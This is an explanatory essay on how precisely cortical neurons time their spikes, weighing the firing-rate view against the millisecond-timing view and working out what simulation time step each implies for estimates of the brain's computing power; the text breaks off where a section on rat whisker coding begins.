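# The temporal precision of neurons and the time step needed to simulate them

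## Spikes, timescales and time steps: the background

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate mainly by spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes all look nearly alike, so it conveys information through their number and timing rather than their shape. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much the timing matters. Some hold that only the number of spikes over tens of milliseconds or longer counts. Others think the brain computes with spike times precise to about a millisecond, and a few argue that some neurons are even more precise.

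The time step needed affects how much computing power it would take to simulate a brain. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, that a machine performs per second. Several researchers have estimated the brain's equivalent to forecast when computers could match it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough. Some estimates of this kind multiply by the number of times per second that a simulation updates each neuron, so assuming updates ten times as frequent raises the estimate tenfold.

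### From one input to one output

A typical neuron has three parts. Its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, collect signals from other neurons and pass them to the cell body, or soma. A long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own spikes away from the soma. A synapse is the junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite, and a neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has on the order of 10,000 of them. The voltage between the inside of the cell and its surroundings, called the membrane voltage, is about −65 millivolts (mV) when the neuron is at rest.

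In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025) recorded from human and rat cortical neurons in slices of brain tissue. They found that a spike travels along the axon at about 0.85 metres per second, covering a little under 0.3 mm in a third of a millisecond. At the synapse with a neighbouring neuron, the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the receiving membrane, so that charged atoms flow in. In mammals at body temperature this takes 0.15 to 0.5 ms, according to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*. The resulting voltage change then spreads down the dendrite to the soma at only 0.07 to 0.09 metres per second, so it takes a millisecond or slightly more to travel a tenth of a millimetre.

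Oláh and colleagues measured about 1.1 ms from the peak of the sender's spike to the onset of a response in the receiver's soma in both species. The separate stages add up to more than that, probably because the overall measurement stops at the first detectable rise in voltage. The rise itself takes longer. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit* (Seeman, Campagnola and colleagues, 2018) found typical rise times of 1.2 to 2 ms in recordings from connected pairs of neurons in mouse and human cortex.

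A single input changes the voltage only slightly, upward at an excitatory synapse and downward at an inhibitory one, while the threshold for firing lies some 20 to 30 mV above rest. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, puts a single excitatory input at around 1 mV and concludes that 20 to 50 input spikes must arrive within a short time to trigger one output spike. Most of the mouse connections that Seeman and colleagues measured were weaker than 0.5 mV, which would raise that number. The inputs have to arrive close together because each voltage change decays, falling in a typical neuron to about 37 per cent of its initial size in roughly 10 ms, a period known as the membrane time constant. If enough inputs coincide and the voltage reaches threshold, it rises by about 100 mV and drops back within 1 to 2 ms. This is the output spike, after which the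 neuron cannot fire again for a brief refractory period.

A single neuron thus combines processes that take a fraction of a millisecond with others that take ten milliseconds, so its timescale depends on which process is meant.

### Three meanings of firing rate

The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, but the term can refer to several different averages, which Brette (2015) distinguishes in *Philosophy of the Spike*. An experimenter can average over time, so that five spikes in half a second make a rate of 10 per second. She can also average over a population. If 1,000 similar neurons fire a total of 10 spikes in one millisecond, the rate is 10 per second for each neuron. Finally, she can present the same stimulus 200 times and average over the trials. If one neuron fires a total of two spikes in the same millisecond of the 200 trials, its rate at that moment is 10 per second.

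Counting spikes over half a second hides any changes within that time, whereas the rate of a large population can change from one millisecond to the next. A brain that used only rates could therefore still be fast if enough neurons carried the same signal. Only the experimenter can use the average over trials, since an animal has to act on a single presentation. All three averages are quantities that someone calculates from spikes. Brette concludes that the real dispute is whether such an average describes the brain's activity well enough, since nobody denies that both rates and spike times vary with what an animal sees or hears.

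### Three meanings of precision

"Precise timing" is just as ambiguous. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, review thirty years of experiments and distinguish six timescales. Most of the dispute concerns three of them.

Spiking precision is how little a neuron's spike times vary when the same input is repeated. To measure it, experimenters repeatedly inject an identical fluctuating current into the cell and record how much the time of each spike varies. The result shows how precisely the cell can fire, whether or not the timing carries information.

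The encoding timescale is the coarsest time resolution at which one can measure the spikes without losing information about the stimulus. To find it, an experimenter presents several stimuli many times each, sorts the spikes into time bins of width $\Delta$, and calculates $I(\Delta)$, the information that the binned spikes give about which stimulus was present. As the bins narrow, $I(\Delta)$ rises and then levels off, and the encoding timescale is the largest bin width at which $I(\Delta)$ reaches its maximum. In sensory areas of the cortex, it ranges from a few milliseconds to about a hundred.

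The readout timescale is the finest spike timing that later brain areas and behaviour use. Panzeri and colleagues call it the encoding-readout intersection timescale, and estimating it requires an animal making choices. For each bin width, the experimenter checks whether the animal chooses correctly more often on trials where the binned spikes indicate the correct stimulus. The readout timescale is the widest bin at which this link reaches full strength.

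Spiking precision, encoding timescale and readout timescale can differ widely in one neuron, as a hypothetical example adapted from an illustration in the same review shows. Suppose that a low tone makes the neuron fire about 20 ms after the tone begins, usually twice, and that a high tone makes it fire about 80 ms after, usually three times. Each spike shifts by no more than 2 ms across repeated trials, so the spiking precision is 2 ms. The tones can be told apart by whether the spikes fall in the first or second 50 ms, so the encoding timescale is 50 ms. Suppose also that the next brain area just counts spikes over the whole 100 ms, so the readout timescale is 100 ms. This area takes two spikes for the low tone and three for the high, and makes some mistakes because the count occasionally varies. A simulation would have to be accurate to about 2 ms to reproduce the spike train, but would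 only need the count to reproduce the animal's choice.

If the two tones instead produced spikes at 20 and 24 ms, the same neuron with the same 2 ms scatter would have an encoding timescale of a few milliseconds. The encoding timescale therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the neuron. For any neuron and set of stimuli, though, the encoding timescale is at least as long as the spiking precision, because a neuron cannot encode a stimulus more finely than it fires. The readout timescale is in turn at least as long as the encoding timescale, because later areas cannot use information that the spikes do not contain.

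### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron ignores the shape of the dendrites and of the spike. It treats the membrane as an electrical circuit with two elements side by side: a capacitor of capacitance $C$, which stores charge, and a resistor of resistance $R$, through which charge leaks out. An input current $I(t)$ divides between them. The leak takes $(u-u_{\text{rest}})/R$, where $u$ is the membrane voltage and $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, and the remainder, $C\,du/dt$, changes the voltage. Multiplying through by $R$ gives

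$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -\,[u(t)-u_{\text{rest}}] + R\,I(t), \qquad \tau_m = RC.$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the membrane time constant. A separate rule produces the spikes. Whenever $u$ reaches a threshold $\vartheta$, the model records a spike at that instant and resets $u$ to a lower value $u_r$.

Without input, a voltage that starts at $\Delta u$ above rest decays as $\Delta u\,e^{-t/\tau_m}$. The online chapter *Integrate-And-Fire Models* of the same textbook also shows that a very short pulse of current carrying a charge $q$ makes the voltage jump by $q/C$, whatever the pulse's duration. If $\tau_m$ is 10 ms, the threshold is 25 mV above rest and each input raises the voltage by 1 mV, then twenty-five simultaneous inputs bring the neuron to threshold. The same inputs at intervals of 1 ms never raise the voltage as much as 10 mV above rest, because the effect of the early ones has largely decayed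 by the time the last arrives. So even this crude model is sensitive to the timing of its inputs, on a scale set by its membrane time constant.

### Time steps, clocks and events

A computer cannot follow a voltage continuously. The usual remedy is to choose a time step $\Delta t$, the interval of simulated time between two updates, and to calculate each new voltage from the last. In the most basic scheme, Euler's method, the update is

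$$u(t+\Delta t) = u(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau_m}\Big(-[u(t)-u_{\text{rest}}] + R\,I(t)\Big),$$

after which the program checks whether $u$ has crossed the threshold. A step of 1 ms means 1,000 such updates per neuron for each simulated second, and a step of 0.1 ms means 10,000. Simulations that update every neuron at every step, whether or not anything has happened to it, are clock-driven.

Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, give the cost of simulating one second in this way. For $N$ neurons that each fire $F$ spikes per second and each send them to $p$ synapses, it is

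$$c_U\,\frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P\,F N p,$$

where $c_U$ is the cost of updating one neuron and $c_P$ that of delivering one spike to one synapse. Only the left-hand term grows as the step shrinks. The number of spikes to deliver stays the same however finely the program slices time. With a firing rate of 1 spike per second, 10,000 synapses and a 0.1 ms step, each neuron receives on average one spike per step, and since an update usually costs more than a delivery, the updates dominate the bill. More detailed neuron models pay twice, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out, because each update involves more arithmetic and the models also need a shorter step.

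Event-driven simulation has no regular clock and updates a variable only when a spike reaches it. This works well for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If the neuron's last input came 7 ms ago, the program multiplies the voltage just after that input by $e^{-7/10}$, adds the new jump and compares the sum with the threshold. It computes nothing for the 7 ms in between, and the spike times are exact. However, the method is harder to program and suits only models whose equations can be solved this way. It also has to process events in the right order. In a large network spread over many processors, a cautious program cannot handle a spike until it has handled every earlier one, and *OACM* (2026) describes how this forces connected neurons to wait for one another.

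Event-driven simulation updates a synapse or neuron only when a spike arrives, while clock-driven simulation updates it at every time step. Which takes less computation depends on how often spikes arrive, and this differs between synapses and neurons. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) compares the two using figures typical of human cortex. At 3 spikes per second, about 3,000 steps of 0.1 ms pass between spikes at a given synapse, so almost all clock-driven updates of the synapse would be unnecessary. But a neuron with 10,000 such synapses receives an input roughly every 0.03 ms, which is more often than once per step. Many simulators therefore use event-driven updates for synapses and clock-driven updates for neurons.

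### Resolution, memory and numerical accuracy

Arguments about the right time step often mix up three separate demands on a simulation. The first is fine resolution. If a circuit responds differently to two spikes 1 ms apart than to two simultaneous ones, a model has to keep the two cases distinct. The obvious way is to use a step shorter than 1 ms, but a clock-driven program can also attach an exact time to each spike and process the spikes in order within the step. Brette and colleagues explain that this gives exact results, for models simple enough to solve, as long as the step is shorter than the shortest transmission delay between neurons, because no neuron can then affect another within the same step.

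Suppose that an input leaves a trace in the cell that fades with a time constant of 200 ms. The program can simulate this trace by storing one number, which it multiplies by $e^{-\Delta t/200\,\text{ms}}$ at each step and increases when a spike arrives. It does not need a record of the past 200 ms, which would take 2,000 entries at a 0.1 ms step. The trace does not require a short step either, since it fades by only about 2.5 per cent in 5 ms. However, other parts of the model may require one. If the trace begins only when several inputs coincide within 2 ms, the step must be short enough for the model to detect that coincidence, however long the trace lasts.

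Numerical accuracy concerns the method of calculation. A clock-driven program that only allows spikes at clock ticks shifts each spike to the nearest tick, and it can miss a spike if the voltage rises above threshold and falls back between two checks. *Bullet Trains* (2026) compared a simple model neuron's spike times, calculated with a 1 ms step, against the exact times. They diverged at nearly every synaptic strength tested. Such errors can force a modeller to use a 0.1 ms step even for a circuit in which no timing detail finer than 20 ms affects behaviour. A better numerical method may remove that need.

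## The case that firing rates are enough

According to the rate view, only a cortical neuron's firing rate carries a signal, and its exact spike times are accidental. The best-known argument for this view starts from the irregular firing of these neurons. A cortical neuron in a slice of tissue fires at even intervals when an experimenter injects a steady current, but the same kind of neuron fires almost at random in an awake animal looking at an unchanging stimulus.

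### The puzzle of irregular firing

The usual measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. The CV is 0 for perfectly regular spikes and 1 for a Poisson process, in which a spike is equally likely at every moment regardless of earlier spikes. *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration* (Softky and Koch, 1993) reports the CV for about 250 neurons in two visual areas of awake macaques. Softky and Koch sorted the intervals by the neuron's firing rate at the time, so that changes in the rate would not raise the CV. The CVs were between about 0.5 and 1.

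That is far more irregular than a neuron that adds up many inputs ought to be. If a neuron fires after every $N$ randomly timed inputs, each output interval is the sum of $N$ input intervals. The mean of that sum grows in proportion to $N$ but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Softky and Koch put the threshold at 20 mV above rest and a single input at no more than 0.5 mV. The neuron then needs at least 40 inputs to fire, so its CV should be at most 0.16.

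They tried several ways to make the model fire more irregularly. A leaky membrane makes a slowly firing neuron irregular, because by the next spike the voltage no longer depends on when the last one occurred, but a fast-firing neuron reaches threshold before much charge has leaked away. To get a CV above 0.7 at 200 spikes per second, the model needed a membrane time constant of a fraction of a millisecond or a threshold that one or two inputs could reach. Letting the inputs vary in size raised the CV by a factor of only about 1.4. They also simulated an anatomically detailed cat neuron whose dendrites passively conducted inputs to the soma. In one set of 100 runs, it fired an average of 104.6 spikes per run with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with about 10 for a Poisson process.

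Irregular firing looked at first like evidence for precise timing. Softky and Koch concluded from it that cortical neurons do not simply add up independent inputs over time. They argued that either the dendrites strongly amplify inputs that coincide within about a millisecond, or the inputs arrive in synchrony.

### Balanced excitation and inhibition

Michael Shadlen and William Newsome drew the opposite conclusion from the same irregularity, arguing in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization* (1994) that the timing of spikes conveys little, if any, information. They developed the argument in full in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons* (1998).

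They began by trying to explain why cortical neurons do not saturate. A cortical neuron has thousands of excitatory synapses, and 10 to 40 input spikes within 10 to 20 ms are enough to make it fire. If just 100 of its inputs were active at 100 spikes per second, it should fire at 200 spikes per second or more, which is about the maximum for cortical neurons. Nearby neurons tend to respond to the same stimuli, so a neuron's inputs are often active together. Yet the firing rates of real neurons vary smoothly between 0 and about 200 spikes per second.

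To find out what could prevent saturation, Shadlen and Newsome gave a model neuron 300 excitatory inputs, each firing randomly at 50 spikes per second, and looked for settings at which the neuron would fire at the same rate. It did so with a threshold of 150 inputs, but it fired at regular intervals, and each input had to be much weaker than measurements suggest. With a threshold of 16 inputs, the membrane time constant had to be 1 ms. This neuron detected coincidences and fired irregularly, much as Softky and Koch had proposed, but real membranes have far longer time constants.

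Shadlen and Newsome then tried the remaining option, inhibition. They set the threshold at 15 inputs and the time constant at a realistic 20 ms, and added 300 inhibitory inputs that each cancelled one excitatory step. The voltage then followed a random walk, and the neuron fired whenever it reached threshold. The neuron's firing rate matched the average rate of its inputs across the whole range, and its CV averaged 0.87 over 128 simulations.

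The model neuron fires irregularly because its excitation and inhibition are balanced. It has no noise of its own, so the same inputs would always produce the same output, and its output's CV stayed near 0.8 even when the input trains were more regular. Because a great many input sequences end in the same output interval, the timing of the inputs cannot be recovered from the output. Shadlen and Newsome inferred that cortical neurons cannot pass on messages in the pattern of their spikes, only in their firing rate.

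Synchrony made no difference in the model either. If 5 per cent of 3,000 inputs fire at 50 spikes per second, 75 input spikes arrive every 10 ms, so many coincide by chance and a few extra coincidences make little difference. Shadlen and Newsome tested this with inputs whose spike counts had a correlation of 0.30. The correlation between two output neurons was 0.29, and neither fired faster than before.

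Some evidence supports the balance between excitation and inhibition. Shadlen and Newsome cite recordings from cat visual cortex in which the bar orientation that most excited a cell also evoked most of its inhibition. Their quantitative account is less secure, because a more realistic version of the model, in which synapses open channels in the membrane, needed synaptic conductances about eight times as large as those measured.

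*Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998) reports a direct test that went against the model. Researchers injected artificial synaptic currents into cortical neurons in slices. The neurons fired as irregularly as they do in a waking brain when the currents mimicked synchronous inputs, but not when they mimicked independent ones. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* adds that the model predicts small, bell-shaped voltage fluctuations, while recordings in living animals show quiet periods broken by large, brief excursions. Cortical inputs therefore seem to be more synchronous than Shadlen and Newsome assumed. This weakens the argument that a neuron must lose the timing of its inputs, but it does not establish that the timing carries information, since a burst of synchronous input could also be a brief jump in the firing rate of a whole population.

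### What a pool of neurons can signal

If the firing rate carries the signal, a single neuron transmits it slowly. A neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces on average 0.2 spikes in 10 ms, so in most 10 ms windows it does not fire. The rate view therefore relies on pools of neurons that carry the same signal.

Suppose that 100 neurons each fire at 20 spikes per second, independently and as Poisson processes. In 10 ms the pool produces on average

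$$100 \times 20 \times 0.01 = 20 \text{ spikes}.$$

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ spikes, or about 22 per cent of the mean. A receiving neuron that counted the spikes could estimate the rate to that accuracy in 10 ms. A single neuron would take a second to fire 20 spikes.

Real neurons in a pool are not independent, because they share some of their inputs, and no amount of averaging removes noise that they all have in common. Let $m$ be the number of neurons, $\mu$ the mean number of spikes from each in the time window, and $r$ the average correlation between two neurons' counts. If each count has a variance of $\mu$, the standard deviation of the pool's count, as a fraction of its mean, is

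$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m\,\mu}}.$$

The error falls towards zero as the pool grows if $r = 0$, but levels off at $\sqrt{r/\mu}$ if the correlation is positive. Shadlen and Newsome report that neighbouring neurons in visual cortex typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.2. They set $\mu = 1$, which makes the window as long as the average interval between one neuron's spikes (50 ms at 20 spikes per second). Their formula gives the following errors.

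| Neurons in the pool | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 53% |
| 50 | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% | 45% |

Adding neurons to a pool hardly helps beyond 50 to 100, and Shadlen and Newsome suggest that groups of this size are the cortex's basic signalling unit. With a correlation of 0.2 between neurons, a hundred neurons are about as accurate as five independent ones. The pool is still faster than a single neuron, which would need five average interspike intervals, or 250 ms, to match the accuracy the pool achieves in 50 ms.

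The 22 per cent error in the 10 ms example is therefore too low. If the shared fluctuations are slow, the correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to the window, from 0.2 in 50 ms to about 0.04 in 10 ms. The error is then about 50 per cent, which is small enough to detect a doubling of the rate some of the time but too large to transmit a finely graded value.

### How fast a population rate can change

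Shadlen and Newsome thought firing rates could change quickly. They presented the responses of a neuron in a macaque's motion-sensitive visual area to 210 repeats of the same pattern of moving dots. Averaged over the repeats, the neuron's firing rate varied between about 15 and 220 spikes per second, and could change within 10 ms or less. They took about 10 ms as the natural timescale of cortical computation.

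A population's firing rate can change even faster. When the voltages of many neurons fluctuate independently, a few are always just below threshold, and a small extra input makes those few fire immediately. The population can therefore respond before a single neuron's voltage has responded fully to the input, which takes some 10 ms because of the membrane time constant.

Tchumatchenko and colleagues measured the effect in 2011. In experiments of this type, researchers inject a cortical neuron with a fluctuating current that imitates background synaptic input in a living brain, and add a small step to the current. They repeat this many times with different backgrounds and treat the pooled responses as those of a population. *Ultrafast population coding and axo-somatic compartmentalization* (2018) reports that in the 2011 study, a step of 20 picoamperes, no larger than the current from a single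 synaptic input, raised the population's firing rate significantly in less than a millisecond.

Another way to measure speed is to use a rhythmic input instead of a step and increase its frequency until the population's rate no longer follows. According to the later version of *Ultrafast population coding*, a response within a millisecond corresponds to following frequencies of up to several hundred cycles per second.

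Theory attributes this speed to the abrupt start of the spike. Ilin and colleagues tested this idea in *Fast Computations in Cortical Ensembles Require Rapid Initiation of Action Potentials* (2013), using recordings from rat cortical neurons and computer simulations. When they made spikes start more gradually, the neurons followed high frequencies less well and the population took longer to respond to a sudden change, according to *Encoding of High Frequencies Improves with Maturation of Action Potential Generation*.

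Populations also respond much more rapidly when their background input fluctuates slowly, as Neef and Möller (2024) note in *Biophysical basis of ultrafast population encoding*. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties*, found that accuracy depends on the number and size of the cells and on how long the background fluctuations last. Because researchers assemble these populations from separate recordings, the neurons in them share no noise. The experiments establish how fast a cortical population can respond, but the signals the brain uses may be slower.

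Even if firing rates often suffice, as Carlsmith thinks, the time step depends on how quickly those rates change. Suppose that the firing rate of a pool of a hundred neurons doubles within a millisecond and that the next area responds immediately. No single spike matters, but a simulation with a 10 ms step would deliver the change up to 10 ms late, and the delay could accumulate from one area to the next. A modeller could save a great deal of arithmetic by replacing the hundred neurons with one variable for their common rate, but the step would still have to be short compared with the fastest change in that rate.

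### Decoding movement from spike counts

Brain-computer interfaces support the rate view. Electrodes in the motor cortex record spikes while a paralysed person tries to move, and a program uses the recordings to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Many such programs use only the number of spikes on each electrode in successive bins of 20 to 100 ms and ignore when each spike occurred within the bin. These programs work, so spike counts must contain much of the information about the intended movement.

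Being able to decode a stimulus from those counts doesn't show that the brain itself relies on them. Brette points out that blood oxygen in the visual cortex also varies with the orientation of a bar that an animal sees. An experimenter could decode the orientation from the oxygen, but nobody concludes that the cortex computes with oxygen. Bins of this width may also discard information in some areas. Panzeri and colleagues put the encoding timescale at 10 to 100 ms in primary visual cortex but at only 2 to 5 ms in the corresponding area for touch. The recordings behind the rate view's main argument came from visual areas, where coarse bins lose less information than in the area for touch.

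### Does variability show that spike times are random?

Defenders of the rate view often argue that because a cortical neuron responds to the same stimulus with different spikes on each trial, its spike times must be random and only its rate can be meaningful. Brette rejects this inference. He also thinks that irregularity within a single spike train doesn't prove that only the rate matters, because the random-looking distribution of intervals in a Poisson process would also let a neuron carry the most information in its spike times at a given rate.

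The state of the brain differs each time a stimulus is repeated. Cortical neurons are active without any stimulus, and the animal's attention and expectations change from trial to trial. Much of what looks like noise in one neuron is shared by many. Brette cites recordings from visual cortex in which the activity of neighbouring neurons predicted much of the difference between one neuron's response on a given trial and its average response. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, also recorded many neurons in visual cortex at once. Two factors largely explained the shared variability, one that scales every neuron's response to the stimulus up or down and another that adds a different amount to each neuron's activity.

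Spike times could even vary from trial to trial because the neurons coordinate them precisely. Suppose either of two neurons can signal the same change in a stimulus, and exactly one of them should fire. Tiny differences in their state decide which one does. Each neuron looks random across trials, but together they produce one well-timed spike every time. If an experimenter replaced them with two independent random neurons that fired at the same rates, sometimes both would fire and sometimes neither would.

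Boerlin, Machens and Denève (2013), in *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks*, built a network in which each neuron fires only if its spike improves the network's running estimate of a signal. The network's spikes are precisely coordinated, yet it fires irregularly and balances excitation with inhibition, the two facts at the centre of Shadlen and Newsome's account. Neither fact can therefore show whether neurons code with firing rates or with precise spike times.

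The best answer available to rate theorists is that their case never required noisy neurons. Shadlen and Newsome's model neuron is deterministic, and their analysis allows for a changing brain state. They divide the variance of the spike count $N$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[N] = \big\langle \mathrm{Var}[N \mid \lambda] \big\rangle + \mathrm{Var}\big[\langle N \mid \lambda \rangle\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate set by the neuron's inputs on a given trial, and the angle brackets denote averages. The first term on the right is the variance that remains when the rate is fixed, and the second is the variance due to changes in the rate across trials. For a Poisson neuron that fires 10 spikes on average and whose inputs have a correlation of 0.2, the two terms are about 10 and 2, which gives a total variance of 12. A shift in attention, or the factors that Lin and colleagues identified,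 would change $\lambda$, which is consistent with the rate view.

Firing rates are enough only if a receiving neuron responds in the same way to any set of input spikes with the same rates. Brette describes a test in which the neuron's input spike trains are exchanged between trials, so that each input keeps its average rate over time but loses its coordination with the others. The question is whether the neuron's response changes. In Shadlen and Newsome's model it should hardly change, because the neuron receives hundreds of inputs for every spike it fires. A neuron driven by a few synchronous volleys would respond much less after the exchange.

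The answer depends on how many inputs are active and how synchronous they are. Shadlen and Newsome assumed that at least 5 to 10 per cent of a neuron's synapses are active at a time, but acknowledged that nobody had measured this in any cortical neuron. They limited their claim to neurons with many active inputs and excluded the auditory brainstem and the visual relay in the thalamus, where a few inputs can reliably trigger a spike. Experiments that add or remove a single spike in living cortex test the assumption more directly.

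## The case that neurons compute at millisecond resolution

According to the millisecond view, the times of individual spikes in the cortex carry information that a count over tens of milliseconds would lose. This code would work only if neurons fired at nearly the same times whenever they received the same input. In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether cortical neurons could do this, because their irregular firing might have come from noise in the process that generates spikes.

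### Injecting the same current repeatedly

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested that process on its own. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs so that a neuron received almost no input from its neighbours, then injected current into its soma through the recording electrode. A computer generated the current, so they could give a neuron exactly the same input about 25 times and compare the spikes.

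The experiments began with a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds. The number of spikes hardly changed from trial to trial, but their timing became steadily less predictable during each trial. The standard deviation was 0.62 ms for the first spike and 31 ms for the last. In a neuron firing 14 times per second, 31 ms is almost half the interval between spikes.

Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid fluctuations to the current to imitate the sum of many excitatory and inhibitory inputs. The fluctuations were random but identical on every trial, and the neuron now fired at the same moments each time, throughout the current. To measure the precision, they picked out the moments when the firing rate, averaged over trials, exceeded three times its mean. With the most effective current, nearly all spikes in each of ten neurons fell at such moments, with a standard deviation of less than 1 ms. Over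 a wider range of currents, the precision was mostly 1 to 2 ms.

Occasionally a spike dropped out or shifted by tens of milliseconds, and a missing spike could disturb the next few. Weak fluctuations made the pattern much less reliable, and slow ones made it less precise. Even so, the spikes were far more precise than the membrane time constant might suggest. This constant, which sets how long a voltage change lasts, averaged about 30 ms in these neurons, more than ten times the typical timing error.

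### Why a steep rise gives a precise spike

A neuron can fire precisely despite a slow membrane because the timing of a spike depends on how steeply the voltage crosses the threshold, and not on how long the voltage takes to decay. Close to the threshold $\vartheta$, the voltage follows roughly a straight line with some noise added:

$$u(t) \approx \vartheta + s\,(t-t_0) + \xi.$$

Here $s$ is the slope, $t_0$ is the moment at which the voltage would cross without noise, and $\xi$ is the noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The voltage reaches the threshold when $s\,(t-t_0) = -\xi$, so the noise shifts the spike by $\xi/s$ in one direction or the other. Over many trials the standard deviation of the spike time, known as its jitter, is therefore

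$$\sigma_t \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{|du/dt|},$$

with the slope taken at the threshold. A steep rise passes through the noisy zone around the threshold quickly, while a shallow one lingers there.

Mainen and Sejnowski measured background noise of 0.05 to 0.5 mV in their neurons at rest. If a fluctuating input raises the voltage by 10 mV in 10 ms, the slope is 1 mV per millisecond, and noise of 0.5 mV produces 0.5 ms of jitter. Under a constant current, the voltage approaches the threshold much more slowly, because the leak grows as the voltage rises. For example, suppose a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a time constant of 30 ms, a threshold 20 mV above its reset value, and a constant current that makes it fire every 70 ms. Its voltage rises by only about 0.07 mV per millisecond as it reaches the threshold, so the same 0.5 mV of noise produces about 7 ms of jitter. Dividing the noise by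 the slope gives only a rough estimate here, because fast noise can push a slowly rising voltage over the threshold early.

Under a constant current, timing errors also add up, because a late spike delays all the later ones. Gutkin, Ermentrout and Rudolph (2003), in *Spike Generating Dynamics and the Conditions for Spike-Time Precision in Cortical Neurons*, simulated a simplified cortical neuron and found that the jitter grew with the square root of the number of preceding spikes. After twelve intervals with 7 ms of jitter each, the total would be $7\sqrt{12} \approx 24$ ms, not far from the 31 ms in the slices. A strongly fluctuating current prevents this build-up, because each steep rise in the input sets the time of the next spike regardless of earlier errors. In the simulation, the last spikes under such a current were as precise as the first.

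When the input slows down, spike timing loses less precision than the slope formula seems to predict, though the discrepancy is probably smaller than it looks. Butts and colleagues (2007) point out that Mainen and Sejnowski lengthened the time constant of their fluctuations 25-fold, which should have made the current 25 times less steep, but that the spikes became at most twice as imprecise. However, the formula uses the slope of the voltage, and a membrane with a time constant of 30 ms smooths out rapid currents, so the voltage slope must have changed far less than the slope of the current.

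Mainen and Sejnowski also averaged the current that preceded each spike, to see what kind of input triggers one. A typical spike followed a rise in current that was steepest 5 to 10 ms before the spike. The rise was about as large as ten excitatory inputs would produce if they arrived within 10 ms, which is a small number for a neuron with thousands of synapses.

These experiments measure a neuron's spiking precision without involving its synapses or dendrites. Mainen and Sejnowski warned that unreliable synapses could make spike timing less precise in a living brain, and that neurons able to fire precisely might not use this ability. The results don't contradict Shadlen and Newsome's argument for firing rates, because the neuron in their model had no noise of its own either. But the results make it unlikely that noisy spike generation explains why cortical neurons fire irregularly. The irregularity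 must come mainly from the inputs, so it may carry information.

### Measuring the encoding timescale

To find out whether it does, experimenters measure the encoding timescale, the widest bin that loses no information about the stimulus. They usually calculate the information in bins of width $\Delta$ as the mutual information,

$$I(\Delta) = \sum_s P(s)\sum_r P(r\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{P(r\mid s)}{P(r)},$$

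where $P(s)$ is the probability of stimulus $s$, $P(r)$ that of the binned response $r$, and $P(r\mid s)$ that of the response when the stimulus is $s$. The result is in bits. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely stimuli apart without error.

Suppose a neuron fires exactly one spike after either of two equally likely stimuli. Stimulus A makes it fire between 10 and 15 ms on 80 per cent of trials and between 15 and 20 ms on the rest, and stimulus B reverses these proportions. With a single 10 ms bin, the count is one on every trial, so it gives no information about the stimulus. With two 5 ms bins, the counts give 0.28 bits. If the spikes are spread evenly within each 5 ms, narrower bins add no information, so the encoding timescale is 5 ms.

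In real data, narrow bins create a statistical problem. A 40 ms response in 1 ms bins has about a trillion possible patterns, but an experiment can sample only a few hundred of them. Chance differences between the responses to different stimuli then look like information, and experimenters have to correct for them.

Panzeri and colleagues collected the encoding timescales that such experiments have found in the cortical areas where each sense first arrives.

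| Sense | Encoding timescale in primary sensory cortex |
|---|---|
| Touch | 2–5 ms |
| Hearing | 5–10 ms |
| Vision | 10–100 ms |
| Smell | 10–100 ms |
| Taste | over 100 ms |

Many of these experiments used natural stimuli, such as recorded sounds or films of outdoor scenes, so artificial laboratory signals alone don't explain the short timescales. The value for hearing is based partly on recordings from auditory cortex by Kayser and colleagues (2010). Panzeri and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the encoding timescale depends on how fast the stimulus changes and is usually a few times shorter than the stimulus's fastest timescale.

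Giving a single value for each sense is also a simplification because one neuron can carry information about different features of a stimulus at different timescales. A coarse measurement may therefore capture one feature fully and miss another. The timescales are also shorter before signals reach the cortex. In the sense organs and the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, they range from a few milliseconds to less than one millisecond in some specialised circuits.

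### Which whisker moved

The clearest evidence for a timing code in the cortex comes from rats, which use their whiskers to locate objects. When an experimenter briefly moves one whisker, neurons in the touch area respond with very few spikes, and those spikes have to indicate which whisker moved.

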